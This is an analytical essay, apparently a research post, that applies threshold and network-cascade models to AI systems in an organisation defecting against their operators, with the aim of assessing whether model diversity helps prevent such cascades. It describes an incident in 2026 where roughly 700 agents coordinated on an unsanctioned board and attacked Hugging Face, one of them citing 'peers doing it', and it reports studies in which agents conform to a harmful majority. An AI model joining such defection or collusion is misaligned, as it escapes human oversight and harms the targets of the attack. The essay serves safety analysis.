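# When Differences Among AI Systems Make Cascading Defection More Likely

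## Why would differences among AI systems be expected to stop a cascade?

Large organisations now run hundreds or thousands of AI systems, and many of these systems can see what the others do because they edit the same code or exchange messages within a team. A group like this can fail in a way that a lone system cannot, because when one system acts against the authority of the people responsible for it (a *defection*), others may do the same in response. A *cascade* is a chain in which each defection causes further systems to defect. It is a *global cascade* if it reaches a large share of all systems, however small its start.

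To prevent cascades, researchers often propose running many different systems instead of many copies of one, so that whatever makes one system defect doesn't affect the rest. Less obviously, variety can also add risk. When systems differ in how readily they join a defection, each one that defects can be just enough to bring in the next. And each separately trained model that an organisation adds may be more likely to defect, or easier to exploit, than the ones it already has.

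*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents (language models that work through tasks with software tools) found one another on an unsanctioned message board during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents ran on a few models, all OpenAI's. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes that once one instance of a model goes wrong in some situation, other instances are likely to follow, and quotes an agent that justified carrying on with the words "peers doing it". Anderson also cautions that the agents that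 found the board may have needed little persuading, because an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

### The threshold rule

The usual tool for reasoning about such chains comes from the sociology of riots. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assumes that people have different thresholds for joining a riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the crowd that must have joined before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for him or her. The costs fall as the riot grows because arrest becomes less likely. Some people, whom Granovetter calls instigators, have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

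An AI system's *activation threshold* is the share of other systems that must have defected before it joins. An *instigator* defects unprompted, and a *hold-out* has a threshold so high that it doesn't join. An AI system might have a threshold for at least two reasons. A system with aims of its own might wait until enough others have defected for the attempt to succeed, while a merely suggestible system might treat its peers' conduct as permission. The second reason is plausible because *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents that each behave well alone can adopt positions contrary to their own preferences under pressure from a majority, and can keep those positions after the agents that applied the pressure have left.

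Let F(x) be the share of systems whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has defected by period t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

A system defects once the share of systems that have defected reaches its threshold. If 60% have defected by now, the systems that will have defected by the next period are exactly those with thresholds of 60% or lower. If F(r) is the share of systems with thresholds of r or lower, defection starting from r = 0 spreads until it reaches the first share for which F(r) = r.

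Granovetter also gives a way to do this graphically. His graph plots F as a curve, with the current share on the horizontal axis and the next period's share on the vertical axis, and includes the 45-degree line on which the two are equal. Moving vertically from the current share to the curve, then horizontally to the line, gives the new share, which can be read off the horizontal axis. Each repetition adds defectors as long as the curve is above the line. The steps shrink to zero where the curve first comes down to the line, and the cascade ends there.

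The best-known example has 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and after a hundred periods everybody is rioting. On the diagram, the curve stays one step above the line all the way up.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is left who would join after seeing just one rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. The curve has dropped onto the line at a single point, which is enough to stop the riot. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical.

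Random sampling can make the same difference. Suppose thresholds across a whole city run evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain a single instigator but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, even though all are drawn from the same city. Two companies that each deploy a hundred AI systems drawn from the same population could likewise see opposite outcomes.

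*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) treats the case of a single instigator and shows that a mostly moderate population has too few low-threshold members for a cascade to get going. The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that everyone reacts to everyone else, thresholds stay fixed, and nobody changes back. In practice, many AI systems see only a few of their peers, and operators can retrain a system or switch it off. Still, the riot that stopped at one person illustrates how a safeguard might work. Nobody was willing to join a lone rioter, so the people who would have joined a larger riot stayed put too. Advocates of diversity hope that an AI system unlike the others will interrupt a cascade in the same way.

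### The case for diversity

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation and outside co-authors, argues that many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and will therefore share ways of failing, security holes and biases. Its reasoning is that training a leading model costs so much more than running it that it pays to make many copies, and that most organisations will find it cheaper to license an existing model than to train a rival. It recommends diversifying both the agents and their underlying models, along with gradual rollouts and monitoring for correlated behaviour.

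Since 2020, some people in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time may all be about equally well aligned or equally badly aligned. They expect developers who compete with the first builder of such a system to mostly copy the method that worked, since a failed training run is expensive, and to use existing AI to help build the next generation. If the systems were badly aligned, they would also be similar enough to coordinate easily. They could wait for the best moment and defect at once, perhaps with no earlier and smaller incident to warn anyone. Dissimilar systems would prevent this, because some would still be working for their operators when others defected.

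Copies of the same model can behave very much alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them picked the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories, but still much less than among people.

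Agents that pick the same branch name aren't necessarily following another agent's example, though. They may be copies of one model responding the same way to the same situation, in which case the threshold rule isn't involved. A shared flaw of this sort enlarges the *seed*, the set of systems that have defected before influence spreads and a cascade begins. Diversity helps most clearly against shared flaws, because a flaw peculiar to one model can seed only copies of that model. A cascade can still follow unless the systems outside the seed have thresholds that the seed doesn't reach, and being a different model doesn't guarantee that.

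Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make the boldest claim for variety in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that full alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should instead cultivate "agentic neurodivergence", in which competing AIs with different or only partly overlapping goals keep one another in check. They write that if the AIs' goals are orthogonal (unrelated to one another), the probability that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

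If each of five models has a 10% chance of turning harmful, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. That chance is so low almost entirely because the models are assumed to be independent. If each model's overall chance were still 10%, but 2 of those 10 percentage points came from an event that turns every model harmful together, the chance that all five turn harmful would be about 1 in 50. Adding more models would hardly lower it.

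It is also unclear how the well-behaved systems would rein in a harmful one. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) reports that in the team's experiments, commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct once they had adopted one. Open-source models shifted more readily and produced a wider range of views, which the researchers count as resilience. But if peers can easily talk a system out of a bad position, they can presumably talk it into one too, which is what it means for a system to have a low activation threshold.

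Models with different names do not always differ in ways that would stop a cascade. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. Buying from more suppliers may not fix the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies correlate more with each other than two weak models from the same company do.

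*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides the best evidence that the right kind of difference helps. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compress together, as a clue to how differently the two models produce text. Pairs that differed more on this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The link was modest (average partial correlation −0.216), but teams of five models picked for this kind of difference and deciding by majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. Difference in the meaning of the answers predicted no such improvement once the compression measure was held fixed.

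Tieman and Markou conclude that diversity protects a system only if it is relevant to the failure in question, and that counting providers or model families gives little information about that protection. The failures they study are wrong answers on tests, so their work leaves open whether two models that err differently would also respond differently to a defecting peer, which is important for cascades.

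### Four things that can differ

So anyone who recommends differences among AI systems should specify which kind they mean. At least four kinds come up in this debate, and they can vary independently.

The *spread* of activation thresholds is how widely they vary around their mean, measured by the standard deviation. Granovetter's crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, has a very wide spread.

The spread of thresholds is different from the number of *distinct models*, which counts separately trained models, however many copies of each are running. Copies of a single model can have widely spread thresholds because they work with different instructions, later training and information. Ten distinct models can also have similar thresholds, if their ten developers trained them to be equally cautious.

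Systems also vary in how many others they observe. A coordinating agent may read reports from hundreds of agents, while one that repairs a single file observes none. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) modelled networks in which each member has a threshold and watches only its neighbours. More varied thresholds made the network more vulnerable to global cascades, while more varied numbers of neighbours made it less vulnerable.

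Two systems may also both be ready to defect but have incompatible aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* accordingly treats conflict, which comes from differing goals, as a separate failure from collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want. Incompatible aims may make two systems less likely to cooperate, but they don't by themselves keep either one from defecting.

Much of the apparent disagreement about diversity shrinks when we distinguish between kinds of diversity. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want variety of aims, Tieman and Markou measure variety among models, and the worrying result in Watts concerns variety of thresholds, so all of them could be right.

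### Three things that "risk" can mean

Risk also needs to be separated into parts. Watts distinguishes the chance that a small seed sets off a global cascade from the size the cascade then reaches. A third part is how abruptly the cascade arrives, which may matter most to operators because it determines whether they have time to act. In the highly connected networks Watts studied, cascades were either small or very large, with little in between, so a long record of small incidents in such a network gives little warning of a large one.

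Whether diversity helps therefore depends on the kind of difference and the kind of risk. The threshold rule can show this with three populations of 100 AI systems. Each population has exactly one instigator, so all three start the same way.

| The other 99 systems | Average threshold of all 100 | Systems that defect | Periods until the last defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.50 | 100 | 100 |
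| Copies, all with threshold 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| Copies, all with threshold 2 | 1.98 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an organisation runs the copies with threshold 2 and replaces them with the varied population. Its average system becomes far more reluctant to defect, yet the cascade grows from one system to all 100. If it had started with the copies with threshold 1, the same swap would leave the final size at 100 but lengthen the cascade from 2 periods to 100. Once ten systems had defected in this slower cascade, the operators could still keep the other ninety from defecting by switching off the one with threshold 10, if they could identify it.

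## How can a wider spread of thresholds start a cascade when the average stays the same?

Replacing identical systems with varied ones usually changes their average threshold too, so it is hard to tell what effect the variety had by itself. Granovetter isolated that effect with a second example, which changes only the spread of thresholds and keeps the average fixed. As in the riot example, everyone observes everyone else.

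The example has 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 25. Granovetter chose this curve because it describes populations in which nothing particular pushes preferences away from their average. Anyone with a threshold below 0 is an instigator, and anyone with a threshold above 100 never joins. When the spread is small, hardly anybody riots. As it grows, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a spread of about 12.2. At still wider spreads, the number falls gradually towards 50.

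The threshold rule gives the outcome for any particular spread. The figures below assume a population large enough for its thresholds to follow the bell curve exactly, and the mean threshold is 25% in all four rows.

| Spread (percentage points) | Instigators | Final share that defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 4% |
| 15 | 4.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 30.9% | 90% |

Widening the spread of thresholds from 12 to 15 turns a minor incident into a cascade in which every system defects, even though the average threshold stays the same.

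### Crossing the gap below the mean

The arithmetic suggests why so small a change has so large an effect, although Granovetter wrote that there was no obvious sociological explanation. A cascade can continue past 10% only if more than 10% of systems have thresholds of 10% or lower. With a spread of 10, only 6.7% do. There are too few willing systems at every level between about 1% and 14%, so a cascade that starts from the bottom stops at about 1%, even though most of the population would join if 15% had already defected.

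A wider spread narrows the gap by creating more instigators and more near-instigators, the systems that join after only a few others. At a spread of 12, the gap has shrunk to between 4% and 8.6%, and at 12.2 it closes. At 15, the share that has defected rises from 4.8% to 9%, 14%, 23%, 46%, 92% and finally 100% in seven periods.

Widening a bell curve adds both willing and reluctant systems, but their effects don't cancel out because systems defect in order of their thresholds. The willing systems start the cascade, and the reluctant ones make no difference until most of the population has already defected. With a spread of 15, almost no system has a threshold above 100%, so the extra reluctance only delays some systems by a period or two. A noticeable number of systems never defect only when the spread is as wide as 50.

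Just past the critical spread, a cascade starts so slowly that an operator could reasonably conclude the incident was dying out. At a spread of 12.5, defection takes 13 periods to reach 10% of a large population, and around 6% it grows by less than half a percentage point per period. Six periods after it reaches 10%, practically every system has defected.

### Finding the critical spread

With a small spread, the curve F on Granovetter's diagram dips below the 45-degree line, which stops the cascade, and later climbs back above it. Widening the spread lifts the curve in the gap between these two crossings. At the critical spread, the curve only touches the line. With any more spread, this part of the curve stays above the line and no longer stops the cascade.

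In *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, Granovetter and Soong (1986) describe the same effect in a market where people buy a product because others have. As the price falls, everybody's threshold falls with it, and sales grow gradually until the curve touches the line. The next small price cut raises sales to the whole population, and the market never settles at the levels in between. They also state that a resting point is stable only if the density of thresholds there, which is the slope of F, is less than 1. Otherwise each small increase in participation causes a larger one.

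So at the critical spread, the curve must meet the line with a slope of exactly 1. Let μ be the mean threshold and σ the spread, both written as shares of the population, and let r be the share at which the curve touches the line. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution and φ its density. Write z = (r − μ)/σ for the distance from the mean to the touching point, measured in spreads. Then:

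- the curve meets the line, so r = Φ(z);
- the slope there is φ(z)/σ, and it equals 1, so σ = φ(z);
- by the definition of z, μ = r − zσ, so μ = Φ(z) − zφ(z).

The touching point lies below the mean, so z is negative. Choosing a value of z gives a mean together with its critical spread. For z = −1.538, the mean is 0.25, the critical spread is 0.122 and the touching point is 0.062, which agrees with Granovetter's 12.2 and his "about six". Other means work the same way:

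| Mean threshold | Critical spread | Instigators at that spread | Final share just below it | Final share just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.054 | 0.8% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.122 | 2.0% | 6% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.241 | 4.9% | 16% | 99% |

*Threshold Models* (2009), a set of lecture notes, works through a case with a mean threshold of 0.40 and a spread of 0.20, which is below the critical value. Participation that starts at zero stalls at 3.3%, but the same population would hold steady at 99.9% if it reached that level.

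Raising the average threshold lets an organisation tolerate a wider spread. One whose systems average 0.40 can tolerate about twice the spread of one whose systems average 0.25. But raising the average by adding a group of very cautious systems also widens the spread, which may cancel the benefit.

As the mean threshold approaches one half, the critical spread approaches 0.399 and the jump shrinks to zero. When the mean is above one half, the cascade cannot pass half the population, however wide the normal distribution, because fewer than half of the systems have thresholds of one half or lower. So if the share that has defected is below one half, the next period's share will be too.

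### Real groups and noisy behaviour

A bell curve describes a large population, and any actual group of 100 will differ from it a little. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew 100 random groups of 100 people each from Granovetter's population at the critical spread. A quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, so the average participation of 25% is a poor guide to any one group. Even if an operator close to the critical spread knew the mean and the spread exactly, the outcome would still depend on chance.

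Macy and Evtushenko then made the individuals slightly unpredictable. In their version, when L percent of the group is active, a person with a threshold of T percent takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a smaller m means more randomness. People can also drop out again. With m = 0.2, people depart from the strict threshold rule about 3% of the time on average. That was enough to take groups of 100 at the critical spread to full participation within about 25 periods. Groups of 1,000 got there in about 10, while groups of 10 stayed hard to predict. Macy and Evtushenko call it a paradox that randomness in individuals makes the group more predictable.

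It looks less paradoxical once randomness is counted as a kind of spread. In a large group, a person who acts on a slightly different threshold each period has the same effect as a set of people with slightly different fixed thresholds. The noise at m = 0.2 is equivalent to a spread of about 9 points. Combined with the existing 12.2, it gives an effective spread of about 15, which is well past the critical value. (Spreads from independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

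This matters for AI because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so copies of one model in the same situation don't always do the same thing. If every system in a large population has a threshold of exactly 25%, defection settles below 1% with m = 0.2. With m = 0.1, it reaches 8% in the first period, 15% in the second and nearly 100% by the seventh. An organisation that runs only one model could therefore still have enough spread for a global cascade.

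### Why the thresholds nearest zero decide

A wider spread starts a cascade only if it leaves some systems willing to defect first and others with thresholds close enough above theirs to follow. Suppose half of a group of 100 systems have a threshold of 5% and the other half have a threshold of 45%. The mean is still 25%, and the spread is 20 points, far above the 12.2 in the normal example, but no system defects first because every threshold is above zero. Even if one system did defect, no other would follow, because a single defector is below the 5% threshold.

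Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, states exactly how close. Take N systems, one of which is an instigator, and list the thresholds of the others from lowest to highest as X(1), X(2) and so on. The cascade can reach k systems only if

X(j) ≤ j/N for every j from 1 to k − 1.

For a cascade to spread, the first recruit must be willing to join when one system has defected, the second when two have, and so on. Suppose one of ten systems defects, and the other nine have thresholds of 8%, 18%, 27% and, for the remaining six, 45%. The three with the lowest thresholds join in turn, which brings the share of defectors to 40%. The other six need 45%, so the cascade stops, although one more defection would have brought them all in.

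This condition also limits the average. For all 100 systems in a group to defect, their thresholds, from lowest to highest, can be at most 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The average can therefore be at most 49.5, whatever the shape of the distribution. The average in Granovetter's original crowd was exactly 49.5.

When the thresholds are drawn at random, the probability that the cascade stops at exactly k systems is the product of three terms: the number of ways to choose the k − 1 recruits, the probability that a given set of recruits meets the ordered condition, and the probability that every remaining system has a threshold above k/N. The second term is the difficult one. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari treated it, for large populations, as the probability that all the recruits' thresholds are low enough for the cascade's final size.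 The later paper shows that this is wrong in general, because the thresholds must also be well spaced. If F(x) = x², so that high thresholds are more common than low ones, the shortcut overstates by many orders of magnitude the chance that a given half of 100 systems can all be recruited.

Fontanari works mainly with the Beta family of distributions, whose density is proportional to

x^(α − 1) (1 − x)^(β − 1) for x between 0 and 1.

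The mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many thresholds lie close to zero, and β controls how many lie close to one. As the threshold approaches zero, the density grows without limit if α is below 1 and falls to zero if α is above 1.

Whether a lone instigator is likely to start a cascade in a large population depends on whether α is above or below 1. Close to zero, F(x) is roughly Cx^α for some constant C. One defector among N systems makes up a share of 1/N, so the expected number of systems willing to follow it is about N × F(1/N), or C × N^(1 − α). If α is above 1, this number falls towards zero as the population grows, and the instigator ends up alone. If α is below 1, the number rises with the population, and a cascade becomes almost certain to start.

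At α = 1, each early defection leads to a constant average of β more, where β is the density of thresholds at zero. If β is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − β) defections, including the first. For β = 0.5 the average is two. Fontanari credits this result to Zeraoulia, and it replaces the figure of 1.20 simulated for the earlier paper. If β is above 1, the chain can grow on its own. The mean threshold at α = 1 is 1/(1 + β), so β is above 1 exactly when the mean is below one half. Evenly spread thresholds, with α and β both equal to 1, are on the boundary between the two cases.

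With the mean held at 0.25, β is always three times α, and a wider spread means a smaller α. At a spread of 0.194, α reaches the boundary value of 1, each early defection brings in three others, and a lone instigator in a large population has a 94% chance of starting a cascade that takes everyone. At a spread of 0.15, α is about 1.8, and the instigator almost always fails in a large population. Among only 100 systems, Fontanari's formula gives a 73% chance that no other system follows the instigator and roughly a 10% chance that all of them do, because the gap is only four or five systems wide and can close by chance.

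Yet the normal population with the same mean and the same spread of 0.15 defects completely. The two populations differ in their thresholds near zero. The bell curve extends below zero, so nearly 5% of the normal population are instigators, who all defect in the first period, while the Beta population has only one instigator. The normal population's density just above zero is about 0.7, so if all but one of its instigators were switched off, the remaining one would produce an average of only about three defections in a large population, counting its own.

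A high average threshold protects against cascades less than the bell curve suggests. A Beta distribution with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 has a mean of 0.6, with many very willing systems and many very reluctant ones. In a large population with these thresholds, a lone instigator leads about a fifth of all systems to defect. In a normally distributed population with the same mean and spread, about 6% would defect, even though that population has many instigators.

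The low end also matters in groups where members don't all see one another. In *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) find the same boundary at α = 1 in networks where each member has very many neighbours. They find that when thresholds on such networks are normally distributed, the density near zero determines whether a tiny seed can spread, and the width of the curve matters only through its effect on that density.

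An organisation that wants to know whether its mix of systems is safe would therefore need to test how many of them defect when nobody else has, and how many more do so after seeing one, two or three others defect. It would learn little from their average reluctance, and not much more from how widely they vary. These behaviours are rare in a well-trained population, so measuring them takes many trials. With a mean of 25%, about 2% of systems would defect unprompted if the spread is 12, and about 5% if it is 15. A sample of twenty systems could easily miss that difference.

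## What changes when each system observes only a few others?

The group with thresholds of 5% and 45% was safe from a lone defector because one system in a hundred is only 1%, which is below both thresholds. Suppose the thresholds stay the same, but each system watches only eight others, chosen at random. A lone defector now makes up 12.5% of what each of its neighbours sees, which is enough to make every neighbour with the 5% threshold defect. Each of those neighbours has seven more, and about half of those will defect too. In a large network of this kind, a single defection almost always leads every system to defect.

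### Watts's model

Watts moved the threshold rule onto a network, where each member's threshold is a share of its own neighbours rather than of the whole population. A share p_k of the members have k neighbours each, the average number of neighbours is z, and the links are otherwise random. Thresholds are also random and do not depend on how many neighbours a member has.

All members start inactive except one, the seed. The others then take turns, in random order, checking their neighbours, and each becomes active if the active share of its neighbours has reached its threshold. Once active, a member stays active.

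Watts assumed that members have few neighbours compared with the size of the network. Short loops are then rare, so a neighbour of the seed is very unlikely to have a second active neighbour. At first, the cascade can therefore spread only through members that need just one active neighbour to activate. Watts calls these members vulnerable. A member with k neighbours is vulnerable if its threshold is 1/k or lower. Similarly, a *vulnerable system* defects when a single neighbour has defected. With a threshold of 0.2, a system is vulnerable if it has five neighbours but not if it has six.

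A cascade can't spread far if the vulnerable systems are scattered thinly among the rest. Watts conjectured that one seed can set off a global cascade only if the vulnerable systems form a connected cluster that spans the network, which means it contains a fixed share of the systems however large the network grows. If the seed is in the cluster or next to it, the whole cluster defects. The remaining systems, which would have ignored one defector, then see two or three, and many of them defect too. Lelarge (2010) proved the condition for random networks in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*.

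### The branching number

Whether such a cluster exists depends on the *branching number*, κ, the average number of further vulnerable systems that one vulnerable system reaches:

κ = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k).

The sum runs over every number of neighbours k from 2 upwards. F(1/k), the share of systems with thresholds of 1/k or lower, is the chance that a system with k neighbours is vulnerable.

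The formula for κ comes from following a random link to the system at its end. A system with many neighbours is at the end of many links, so the chance of arriving at one with k neighbours is kp_k/z, which is larger than p_k if k is above average. That system is vulnerable with probability F(1/k). If it is vulnerable, it can spread the defection through k − 1 links, since the defection arrived through the remaining one. κ is the product of these three quantities, summed over all k.

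If κ is below 1, each round of defections is on average smaller than the last, and a tiny seed dies out. If κ is above 1, a tiny seed can start a global cascade, but κ alone doesn't give the probability of a cascade or the share of systems it would reach.

Lelarge's version also allows for missed signals. If a defection influences each neighbour only with probability π, κ is multiplied by π. If an organisation kept four in ten of these signals from taking effect, π would be 0.6, and a κ of 1.5 would fall to 0.9.

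### Too few links, or too many

In his simulations, Watts built random networks of 10,000 members, gave everyone the same threshold, and switched on one member at a time. Global cascades occurred only when the average number of neighbours was between a lower and an upper limit, both close to those the formula predicts. For a shared threshold of 0.18, the predicted limits are just above 1 and about 5.8.

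Below the lower limit, the network is split into disconnected groups, so a cascade can't spread beyond the group where it starts. Just above the limit, cascades of all sizes occur, but larger ones are steadily rarer.

Near the upper limit, members have plenty of links, but most have so many neighbours that one defector can't move them. Nearly every initial defection happens among these members and spreads no further. But a small cluster of vulnerable members still spans the network, and once it has defected, the cascade spreads through the dense links to almost everyone else. In one set of 1,000 trials close to this limit, on networks of 1,000 members, Watts recorded a single global cascade. He saw nothing to distinguish the shock that caused it from the ones that died out, so a long record of small incidents gives little warning in a network like this.

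Watts then let thresholds vary along a bell curve with the same mean as the common threshold, using standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. Each increase in spread made global cascades possible at higher average thresholds and in better-connected networks. He derived these results from the formula and reports that simulations agreed. For a mean threshold of 0.18, a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the upper limit for global cascades from an average of 5.8 neighbours to about 7.9. A tiny seed could therefore set off a global cascade in a network with an average of seven neighbours if thresholds varied by this amount, but not if they were identical.

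### A network with eight neighbours each

The formula is simplest when every system has the same number of neighbours. With eight each, it reduces to κ = 7F(1/8), so everything depends on the share of systems with thresholds of 0.125 or lower. For thresholds that follow a bell curve, κ is:

| Mean threshold | No spread | Spread 0.05 | Spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

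When the mean threshold is 0.2, identical systems all ignore a single defecting neighbour. A spread of 0.05 puts 7% of systems at or below 1/8, and a spread of 0.1 puts 23% there, enough to lift κ above 1. When the mean is 0.1, identical systems all follow a single defecting neighbour, and a wider spread raises some thresholds above 1/8, so those systems no longer do. Spread therefore increases the share of systems that follow a single defector when the mean is above 1/8 and reduces it when the mean is below.

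But the two effects aren't equally useful to an operator. Widening the spread can make a resistant network vulnerable to a tiny seed when the mean is above 1/8, but it can't make a vulnerable network resistant when the mean is below 1/8. At least half of any bell curve lies below its mean, so at least half of the systems will still defect after seeing at most one neighbour do so, and the formula gives a κ of at least 3.5.

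A bell curve also puts some thresholds at or below zero, which makes those systems instigators. *A simple model of global cascades on random hypergraphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the condition that excludes them by replacing F(1/k) with F(1/k) − F(0). At a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1, this lowers κ from 1.59 to 1.43, which doesn't change the conclusion. In practice the situation is worse, because 2.3% of the systems are instigators and a large network wouldn't need an outside shock to start a cascade.

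The harm can occur without instigators, however. Suppose a fifth of the systems have a threshold of 0.12 and the rest have 0.22. The mean is again 0.2 and the spread is only 0.04, but κ is 1.4. In a large network, one randomly chosen defector has about a 62% chance of starting a global cascade, which reaches nearly every system.

### A minimum threshold

Now suppose half of the systems have a threshold of 0.13 and half have 0.27. The mean is still 0.2 and the spread has risen to 0.07, but κ is zero because no system has a threshold of 1/8 or lower. However widely the thresholds vary, if they are all above 1/8, every system in the eight-neighbour network needs more than one defecting neighbour before it defects, so a lone defector can't cause any other system to defect.

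So an organisation could let its more cautious systems vary as much as it liked, provided it guaranteed the minimum for every system, or for enough of them to keep κ below 1. If each system has eight neighbours, κ reaches 1 when one system in seven is vulnerable.

The minimum threshold that protects a system from a single defector depends on how many neighbours it has. A system that watches three others needs a threshold above one third, while a coordinator that watches 200 needs one just above 0.5%. To protect every system, a shared minimum would have to suit those with the fewest neighbours, but a minimum just above one third is enough to prevent a global cascade. Lelarge showed that a single randomly chosen defector can't start one in a random network where every system has the same threshold above one third. Only systems with one or two neighbours could then defect because of a single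 neighbour, and they can pass a defection along a chain but can't make it branch.

*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives an exact test that works on any network, even one whose members influence one another unequally. No group of up to k seeds can recruit anybody if, for every member, the k strongest influences on it add up to less than its threshold. If they reach the threshold for even one member, some group of k seeds can recruit that member. In the eight-neighbour network, each neighbour counts for 1/8, so every threshold must be above 1/8 to protect against one seed and above 1/4 to protect against two.

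Harris and Topaz's test is stricter than κ < 1 because they count a single recruit as a cascade. It also reveals a weakness that κ does not show. Suppose one of a system's eight neighbours is a coordinator whose conduct counts for half the total influence, and the other seven share the rest equally. A system with a threshold of 0.2 would not defect if two ordinary neighbours did, because together they count for only 0.14, but it would defect if the coordinator alone did. It would need a threshold above 0.5 to be safe from the coordinator's defection.

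### Unequal numbers of neighbours

Watts also tested networks in which every member had the same threshold but the number of neighbours varied widely, following a power law with exponent 2.5. Most members had few neighbours and a small number had very many. These networks were much less vulnerable to random shocks than networks with the same average number of neighbours but less variation.

Both kinds of variety create vulnerable members, but they have opposite effects. Watts explains that a member with a low threshold can still be well connected, so it can defect early and pass the defection to many others. A member that is vulnerable only because it has few neighbours can pass it to only those few.

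The effect can be large. For example, when every system has a threshold of 0.2, a vulnerable system can have at most five neighbours. If every system has exactly five, κ is 4. If half have two and half have eight, the average is still five, but κ drops to 0.2. This is because the systems with eight neighbours do not defect when only one neighbour does, and each of those with two can pass a defection to only one other.

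Unequal numbers of links don't always protect against cascades, though. With the same threshold and exactly eight neighbours each, κ is zero. If half of the systems have five neighbours and the other half eleven, the average is still eight, but κ rises to 1.25, because the systems with five are vulnerable and have enough links to keep a cascade going. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal did find that more unequal networks had a narrower range of connectivity in which a tiny seed could spread, but they warn that this result is specific to the family of networks they chose.

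The protection also depends on the shock landing at random. A highly connected system (a *hub*) is seldom vulnerable itself, but if an attacker takes it over, it exposes many others. If the vulnerable cluster makes up a share S of the network, Watts estimates the chance that a seed with k neighbours sets off a global cascade as

1 − (1 − S)^k.

When S is 1%, a seed with eight neighbours has about an 8% chance, and one with 200 neighbours has about an 87% chance. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) similarly finds that cascades need fewer seeds when the seeds are the best-connected members. If the network consists of separate modules, however, a cascade can spread between them only if there are enough links connecting them, whichever members start it.

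Hubs are a less important cause of cascades that nobody started deliberately. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) found in simulations of public opinion that, under most conditions, a critical mass of easily influenced people drove the large cascades, rather than the most influential people.

The networks AI agents form among themselves seem to be very unequal. Moltbook is a social platform on which only AI agents post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) studied 6,159 agents from the platform's first three and a half days and found that a few accounted for much of the activity, and that two agents were about three steps apart on average. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. If agents in a company formed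 a similar network, random failures might be less likely to spread than the average number of links suggests, but the few hubs would need disproportionate protection. However, posting on a social platform is very different from defecting, and the agents that get the most attention may not have the relevant kind of influence.

### When do more connections help a cascade?

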